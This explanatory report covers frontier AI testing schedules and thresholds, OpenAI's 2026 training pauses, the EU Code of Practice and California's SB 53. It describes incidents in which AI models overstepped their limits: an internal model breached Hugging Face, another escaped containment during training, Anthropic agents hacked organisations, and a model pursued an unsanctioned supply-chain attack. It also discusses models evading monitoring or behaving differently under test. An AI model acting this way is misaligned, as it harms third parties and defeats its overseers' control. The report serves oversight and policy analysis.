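In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. By the time the review came out, nearly four months had passed since the coverage date and Anthropic had released newer models, the same problem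 that the organisers of the wet-lab trial had run into.

According to Mowshowitz, estimates of the speed-up rose in the system cards published in between, from 1.5 times or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A rule that left out internal models would therefore have delayed the warning.

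Anthropic changed its position within two weeks that autumn, mostly in documents for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the steps:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned in a share prospectus that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened.
- On 2 November, along with its warning that it might soon meet the threshold, it admitted that this had already happened in the past.
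- On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met.

The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and the policy allows this because it covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a sensible way to detect sooner that a threshold has been crossed when measuring it takes months of data.

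However, a determination based on expectations is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its investigation, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing them. Anthropic could have published a range for the expected speed-up without revealing how it trains its models.

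The consequences of the determination are also unclear, and Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating them. The policy doesn't require a halt at this threshold, but Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It also plans to have at least one outside expert review its reports on this work.

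A separate rule makes a full external review compulsory if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold but that its newest model had not, so it could argue that the rule doesn't yet apply. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. It would be simplest for Anthropic to treat the review as compulsory from now on. Otherwise, the company could meet the threshold because it expects a model to cross it, but the safeguards would apply only after that model arrives.

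### Whether costly thresholds go undeclared

Williams and Freund analyzed version 3.0 for GovAI's research blog soon after it appeared. They were rather negative about it at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that Anthropic no longer implied that it would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. They thought this made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

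They also acknowledge that the old promise was weaker than it looked. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Some people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The new policy contains narrower promises. For instance, Anthropic will delay development if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

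One argument for the change is that the old thresholds created a bad incentive. If declaring a threshold crossed forces a company to pause or to buy extremely expensive security, its leaders have a reason not to declare it. The incentive is strongest when honest experts disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company can then side with the experts who think it hasn't, without anyone lying, whereas denying that the model had crossed the threshold would be embarrassing if it scored far above it.

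Anthropic's record is consistent with this, but it is too short to prove it. The company acted on a doubt in May 2025, when the safeguards were nearly ready and affordable. It declared the research threshold met in November 2026, under a policy that no longer implied a pause. But legal risk could also explain that declaration, which appeared in a prospectus. A company that misleads investors about its risks can be sued, so Anthropic had a reason to be frank that it doesn't have in a voluntary report.

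Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have let others overtake it. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more. Williams and Freund prefer this option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the risk reports, particularly the information about internal models, and note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

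That defence depends on the publications having some of the effect that the pause used to have, and the evidence so far is mixed. The reports led to specific and useful criticisms from METR. But Anthropic announced its most important threshold finding in an amended prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Williams and Freund had warned that a report of high risk would not draw the same reaction as a pause, and a sentence in a financial filing draws even less of a reaction.

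They also criticize Anthropic for still setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the trust did not use this power for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals and a board vote before releasing models above a certain level.

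Having an outside reviewer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would address the incentive more directly than reducing the burden that crossing it brings. Anthropic's leaders could not then avoid that burden by choosing the more convenient reading of the evidence. The reviewer would need access to the private data, which METR has shown is possible, and would have to decide within weeks rather than months.

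Anthropic could also phase in the requirements over several steps. Its policy already mentions that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.25 times could require monthly measurements, 1.5 times an outside review, and 1.75 times the central records and stronger security. Each declaration would then impose a smaller burden than declaring that a single threshold at 2 had been crossed, and a disagreement about whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03 would matter much less. Under this scheme, the estimate in September's system card would have triggered an outside review about six weeks before Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

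## Testing before internal use: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

A test just before public release protects customers and anyone they might harm. But by then the model has usually existed for months, and the developer's own staff may have used it for weeks. In 2026, OpenAI's models caused harm before release. The company paused training twice and added checks at earlier stages.

### Harm before release

METR made the general case in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff can misuse it, or the model can act against its developer's wishes. The company can also use it to automate research and build a stronger model before anyone outside has examined the first one. METR concluded that tests before release are useful but not enough.

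A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of tests matters. A developer trains a model for 16 weeks, gives it to staff at the end of week 16 and releases it at the end of week 24. The model crosses a capability threshold at the end of week 6, but nobody notices. If tests are perfect and instant, the delay in detecting the crossing depends only on the testing schedule.

| When the developer tests | When it finds out | Weeks in which a thief could take a dangerous model that nobody knows is dangerous | Weeks of staff use before it finds out |
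|---|---|---|---|
| Just before release | Week 24 | 18 | 8 |
| Just before staff use | Week 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Every four weeks from the start of training | Week 8 | 2 | 0 |

The eight weeks of staff use matter most for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and the other is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks), sustained for several months. At that speed, the developer in the example could finish two new generations before it tested the first model for release. If "several months" means three, about three generations would pass before the developer could confirm the second sign.

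The framework already addressed some dangers that arise before release. A model at the High level for biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before public release, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before giving staff broad access, rather than afterwards.

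### The July breach and the first pause

OpenAI had two warnings that month. One came from a limited staff trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole work sessions, and then restored limited access.

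The breach of Hugging Face's systems was more serious. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A test scheduled for just before release would never have been run on that model.

OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

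In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the breach and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. In September, it attributed the two-week pause to the breach alone. The first pause was therefore mainly a response to harm that had already happened, and a scheduled test would not necessarily have prompted it.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

The evidence about Astra came from a few days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day.

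A model reaches that level if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, or zero-days, "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Both criteria are specific about the kind of attack but include no numbers, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how good a target's defences must be.

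OpenAI took 25 more days to reach a firm conclusion. It considered the benchmark results and also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built complete attacks from them. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that "all together" its investigation showed that Astra met the threshold. It did not name a score that would have determined whether Astra met it.

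The published examples come from browser software and one operating system, whereas the threshold refers to many critical systems. Extending the result to other systems is reasonable, because these are among the hardest targets and wrongly calling a model safe would be worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. But a company that wanted to avoid the finding could have argued from the same results that two kinds of software aren't "many". OpenAI also paraphrased the threshold loosely, writing that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs occasional human help would meet that description but not the framework's wording.

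A written rule for doubtful cases would have made the decision easier to check. For example, the framework could have named ten hardened systems in advance and counted a model as Critical if it broke into four of them unaided. Testers would have had to replace systems as defenders improved them, but outsiders could have seen how close Astra came to the threshold.

### Safeguards before Astra's release

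OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm: an attacker might use it, or the model might take unauthorised action by itself. To guard against attackers, the company trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusals alone would still be weak protection. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. Other monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that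 these checks can also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model, and released it as GPT-6 Astra in early September. It published the refusal rate but not the minimum rate it would have accepted for release.

The framework contains a stricter rule that OpenAI never had to apply in full. If a model is Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. METR lists such conditions for halting as a common element of companies' safety policies. In August, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, but it let other work continue. It restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient.

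OpenAI deserves credit for acting while it was still unsure. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks. But the order of events reveals a loophole, because a company can avoid a compulsory halt by keeping its finding provisional until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI could close it by applying the halt as soon as it can't rule out the Critical level. False alarms would then be more disruptive, which would give the company a reason to build tests that quickly show whether a model has reached that level.

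### The second pause

On 20 September, about two and a half weeks after Astra's release, another internal research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

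A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule that staff are expected to pause work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. If the September alert fell under that rule, the stop came about two hours late.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, following the July breach | 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluations and use of tools by the most capable models |
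| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Confirmation that the fixes worked, and more adversarial tests |
| What followed | Smaller runs first, then the large one on 28 August | A fresh training run to replace the model involved |

The second pause covered evaluations as well as training. A developer loses little by not testing a model that isn't changing, but OpenAI also gave up the chance to catch up on capability tests during the pause. A developer that pauses to find out whether a model is dangerous would need to keep running at least the safest tests.

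Replacing the model also affects the testing schedule. OpenAI planned the new run with additional alignment improvements, so its checkpoints could differ from the old ones in skill and behaviour. Testers can use the old scores to help forecast when an ability will appear in the new run, but not to clear the new model.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published early guidelines for the documentation it wants before a frontier training run continues. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour, and safety arguments for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

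In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, which also examines its safeguards, before moving to the next stage. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so its own good behaviour matters more.

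OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls on research. The models haven't finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do, as when 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. A capability test of one agent may be weak evidence of what 10,000 can do together.

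The checks differ in how clearly OpenAI has said what counts as passing.

| Check | What it covers | Stated pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Safeguards, operating practices and past incidents | OpenAI was still writing the framework in September |
| Before staff use a model outside its isolated environment | Whether it evades restrictions, how it behaves in replayed coding sessions and how easily people can monitor it | No score in 日本時事新聞's account |
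| Before public release | Abilities, behaviour, resistance to automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside tests | Capability thresholds in words; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| After a serious security alert | Whether it is a false alarm | Staff pause the work if they can't establish this within 30 minutes |
| After an order to halt research work | How quickly models stop producing output | 35 seconds |

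The only numbers in the table apply to emergencies. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard, but an outsider can't tell how much evidence the standard requires. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations. The Future of Life Institute wants them to lose that power.

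OpenAI could publish a minimum standard for behaviour, such as no deliberate evasion of restrictions in 1,000 independent test runs, and use its judgement only for models that meet it. It would still need to monitor those models. A model that passed could have a true evasion rate as high as about 0.3%, or up to 3,000 failures if staff gave it a million tasks. The rate could be higher still if the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them.

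Monitoring also uses computation. OpenAI estimated in August that, where monitoring was applied, it added about 20% to the computation needed to run models. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could then do about 83% as much work as before. This is a small loss compared with a two-week halt in training, and monitoring gives staff evidence of behaviour that planned tests did not produce.

The 35-second limit addresses only part of what went wrong in September. It runs from the moment someone gives the order, so it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. OpenAI now also has a system that automatically stops the work if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The company should test that system as regularly as it tests the models.

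### When the tests are dangerous

Several of the year's incidents began in tests. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach so that testers could see the full extent of the risk. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's agents also left a test environment and hacked three organisations. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain, the software that other people's systems depend on.

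AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until about October. On 1 October, it described recent security changes to its tests and the work that remained. On 12 October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices AISI thinks AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry on them.

A testing schedule needs a rule for such interruptions. OpenAI had said in August that government agencies and safety organisations would test Astra, and had promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. If a government tester has to stop, a developer can wait, find another tester or go ahead without the test. Going ahead will be tempting close to a launch, so the developer should decide beforehand which test results it must have.

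Earlier testing can make accidents more likely. Halfway through training, a model hasn't finished learning to follow restrictions, and testers may remove some of its existing safeguards. Waiting until safety training is complete makes the test safer, but until then nobody will know what the model could do if it were stolen or what it could do inside the company.

Early results can also understate what the finished model will be able to do. The gap is usually larger halfway through training than a few weeks before release. An unfinished model may be able to describe many software flaws but not yet use a debugger or follow a plan over hundreds of steps.

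A developer can reduce both problems by running the safest tests first. Written questions and short exercises on isolated code need no network, and testers can give them to every checkpoint. If the scores rise faster than expected, the developer can strengthen containment before letting the model attempt long attacks with tools. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it required its strictest security for work involving Astra because the model might be Critical. Testing in this order can't remove the risk altogether, because the test that first reveals a dangerous ability always runs under safeguards the developer chose before it knew about that ability. The developer should therefore choose safeguards for the highest score it considers plausible, not the score it expects.

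Some failures will appear only in real use, as they did in the July staff trial. OpenAI took that experience as support for gradual deployment. It now also tries to imitate real use beforehand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. A sensible first step after the simulation would be to give the model to a few dozen staff, with no access to critical systems, and hold a second review before anyone else uses it.

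## Trigger points and six-month updates: the European Union's Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the testing rules described so far and could change them at will. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required companies that offer the most advanced models in the European Union to assess and reduce severe risks. The Act states this duty in general terms, and a code of practice gives the details, including when to test and what a threshold must look like.

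### Whom the Code covers and who enforces it

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these rules in a chapter on safety and security. The chapter applies only to models "with systemic risk", which are roughly as capable as the most advanced ones and could do harm across society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

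Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which takes less paperwork than other methods but isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta isn't on the list, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses companies that choose another way to comply.

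For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

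Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

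### When developers must test

Signatories must assess a model throughout its life, but most of the tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The developer runs them at "trigger points", which it chooses, describes and justifies in its safety framework. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses to answer, or what tools it has. Several of these are sources of new ability that effective compute doesn't measure. The Code doesn't specify how many trigger points a developer needs or how far apart they may be.

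Before placing a model on the market, the developer must complete a full assessment. The developer identifies the severe risks, analyses each one with tests and estimates, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The developer can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still valid.

The developer must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer can provide such a reason. Events outside the company can too, such as a serious incident involving a similar model or a big improvement in testing methods. A rule based only on releases and updates would not cover these outside events.

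If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. In other cases, it only has to finish within "a reasonable amount of time".

For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update in three cases:

- The model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed since the last report.
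- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that the developer can treat as a safe reference. Among other things, it must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.

The second exception could apply often at a company that releases models quickly. If a company releases a more capable model every 52 days, about OpenAI's recent pace for major models and upgrades, the next release is less than 30 days away on about 58% of days. The new model needs its own full assessment, but the old model may stay on sale with an outdated one, and the Code doesn't specify what happens if the new model is late.

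Under the Code, evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The same standard applies to the independent outside evaluators whom a developer must normally involve. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, far less than the 20 in the Code's example. However, because the 20 days are an example and not a minimum, a company can argue that less time was enough.

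The Code also gives some outside evaluators free access to models after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives the evaluators a firmer right to publish than outside testers have had under OpenAI's contracts for unreleased models.

The developer must give the AI Office its report by the day of release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version first. The developer can release the model without waiting for the Office to read either version.

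### What the thresholds must look like

Developers must define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. Each tier must be measurable, and the developer must outline the safeguards needed once a model reaches it. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer still has a threshold to test the next version against.

The Code requires tiers for four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. For any other severe risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

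The developer must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the test, abilities that the testers failed to elicit, and safeguards that might not work. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin.

The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions. These forecasts will often be wrong, but the AI Office can use them to check the testing schedule. For example, a developer that expects to reach the next tier in four months would find it hard to justify light tests six months apart.

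### One developer's year

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant in Europe. The developer has set its next cyber tier at 70% on a collection of hacking tasks and uses a safety margin of 12 points, so it acts at 58%. It chooses to run light tests after every eight weeks of training, 13 weeks after each report to the AI Office, and whenever the model gets a new tool. At the start of the year, a new model is partway through training.

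| Week | What happens | Score | Why it happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light test of the unfinished model | 38% | Developer's own trigger: eight weeks of training |
| 9 | Light test at the end of training | 46% | Developer's own trigger: eight more weeks |
| 10–13 | Full assessment by staff and outside evaluators | 50% | The Code: before release |
| 16 | Release, and first report to the AI Office | – | The Code: report due by release |
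| 29 | Light test | 51% | Developer's own trigger: 13 weeks after the report |
| 38–41 | Second full assessment, after several small updates | 54% | The Code: needed for the six-month report |
| 42 | Updated report to the AI Office | – | The Code: six months after the first |
| 47 | Light test with a new debugging tool | 60% | Developer's own trigger: new tool |

The result in week 47 is above 58%, so the developer has to treat the model as having reached the next tier. The developer must finish another full assessment and put the necessary safeguards in place before releasing the tool to customers. If the evaluators take four weeks again, customers can't get the tool before the last week of the year. The developer must also review its whole framework within 12 months of the release.

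Without the developer's own triggers, the fixed rules would have required only the two full assessments, and nobody would have tested the model during training. The new tool might still have led to a test, since the Code lists additional tools as an example of a material change. But staff would first have had to judge, without a test result, that this tool made a material difference.

### How OpenAI fills in the rules

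OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company wrote for the Code. It covers much smaller harms than researchers had in mind in 2023, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But its trigger points are much vaguer than the imagined developer's. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, at points that "may include" the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

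Neither trigger includes a date, an amount of compute or a stage of training. The second is partly circular, because a company often has to test a model to find out whether its risk profile has changed.

OpenAI's six-month rule is also looser than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, while OpenAI promises to determine every six months whether an update is needed. OpenAI also exempts a model if its capabilities haven't "materially" changed. The Code's exception doesn't include that word, and it also depends on whether the model's tendencies and the tools it can use have changed. A model with a few small improvements could therefore be exempt under OpenAI's rule but not under the Code's.

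The framework has three tiers for each of three risks. The lowest tier covers models that add little danger or give limited help, and the table summarises the other two.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Gives small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
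| CBRN | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None published | None published |

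The missing tiers for manipulation seem to conflict with the Code, which requires them. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, which are easier to detect from patterns of use. But Google DeepMind already has an alert threshold for persuasion, so it is possible to set one.

The published framework's highest cyber tier, Tier 3, has the same wording as the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Astra has reached that level, and the Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI therefore needs a fourth cyber tier and a forecast of when its models will reach it. The published framework is undated and may be older than Astra.

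Another difficulty in applying the loss of control tiers is that Tier 2 combines skill at long tasks with the ability to evade monitoring, and a model could easily have one without the other. A model that excels at long engineering tasks but can't evade monitoring doesn't clearly belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

In other respects, OpenAI follows the Code's intent. Before testing, it sets the scores that would indicate a new tier, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. But it publishes neither those scores nor its forecasts. The AI Office may know more than the public, because signatories must give it their full, unredacted frameworks.

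### The first requests and models that stay in-house

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

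In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a harder case, in which the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

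Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model is outside the Act just because they never release it.

Even if Andrš is right, the Code's testing rules are weakest for such models. For a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, the full assessment before release is never required. The Code requires light tests throughout a model's life, and it allows a developer to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the timing of those tests depends on the developer's own trigger points, and OpenAI's published ones don't mention internal use.

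The Office could test a model itself if it had doubts, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. A unit of that size can investigate a few serious cases in depth but will have to rely on developers' own tests for most models.

### Whether the Code should set the numbers

The main criticism of the Code is that it holds companies to standards they choose themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers must justify their criteria but have a lot of freedom over what counts as an adequate justification. Many of these seemingly technical choices are judgements about which mistakes to risk. For example, when Astra refused some tasks in its capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, which reduces the chance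 of missing a dangerous ability.

Suppose two developers test identical models, each of which solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 25 and fails 35. One developer counts refusals as successes and reports 65%, while the other counts them as failures and reports 40%. If both have set a tier at 60%, only the first has to strengthen its safeguards.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Each developer would report what it decided at each point, so the Office could compare companies and question the outliers. GovAI found a similar problem in biology, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ too much to compare easily. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological work, and a named response for each capability threshold.

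Both proposals would make developers' choices easier to see, but neither would stop a developer from choosing a convenient tier. The Code lets developers update their frameworks if they record what changed and why, and it doesn't forbid them from doing so after they see a model's test results and before they release it. The next revision could fix this by requiring developers to judge each model by the tiers and scores in force when testing began.

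Defenders of the Code's flexibility reply that fixed numbers would soon go out of date. Martino Lena partly agrees, and thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. The short history of company rules supports this view. If the EU had written METR's one-hour limit from 2024 into law, all the leading models would now exceed it, and it would no longer help identify the dangerous ones. Triggers based on effective compute have also become outdated.

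This reply works better for scores than for dates. A calendar deadline doesn't depend on how developers train their models, and the Code already contains several. The six-month limit could become too long as progress speeds up, but it would still lead to a test, which a vague trigger may never do.

The EU could therefore let developers define the tiers but itself set a maximum interval between light tests, such as a month while a frontier model is in training. Automated tests are cheap enough to run this often, and developers could add other triggers of their own. The Office could revise the interval if developers forecast that they would reach the next tier sooner than expected.

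The AI Office has begun to ask whether outside evaluators who work inside AI companies should have continuous, periodic or fixed-term access. The question is one of those in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, which invites experts to a workshop on such evaluators in January 2027.

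## Government tests and proposed mandatory checks in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European Code. Congress has not required developers to test frontier models, so the binding rules come from the states, starting with California. In August 2026 the White House added voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, and by December Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had each proposed stricter checks.

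### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's measure of effective compute left out.

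These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also explain how the developer uses outside testers and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

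| What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| It releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, by the day of release |
| It assesses catastrophic risks from its own use of models | Send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |
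| A critical safety incident occurs | Report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| It materially changes its framework | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| A year passes | Review the framework |

Under the second row, the state receives information about models the public may never see. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting a minimum number of assessments, so a developer that assessed its internal models once a year could have little new to send in the other three quarters.

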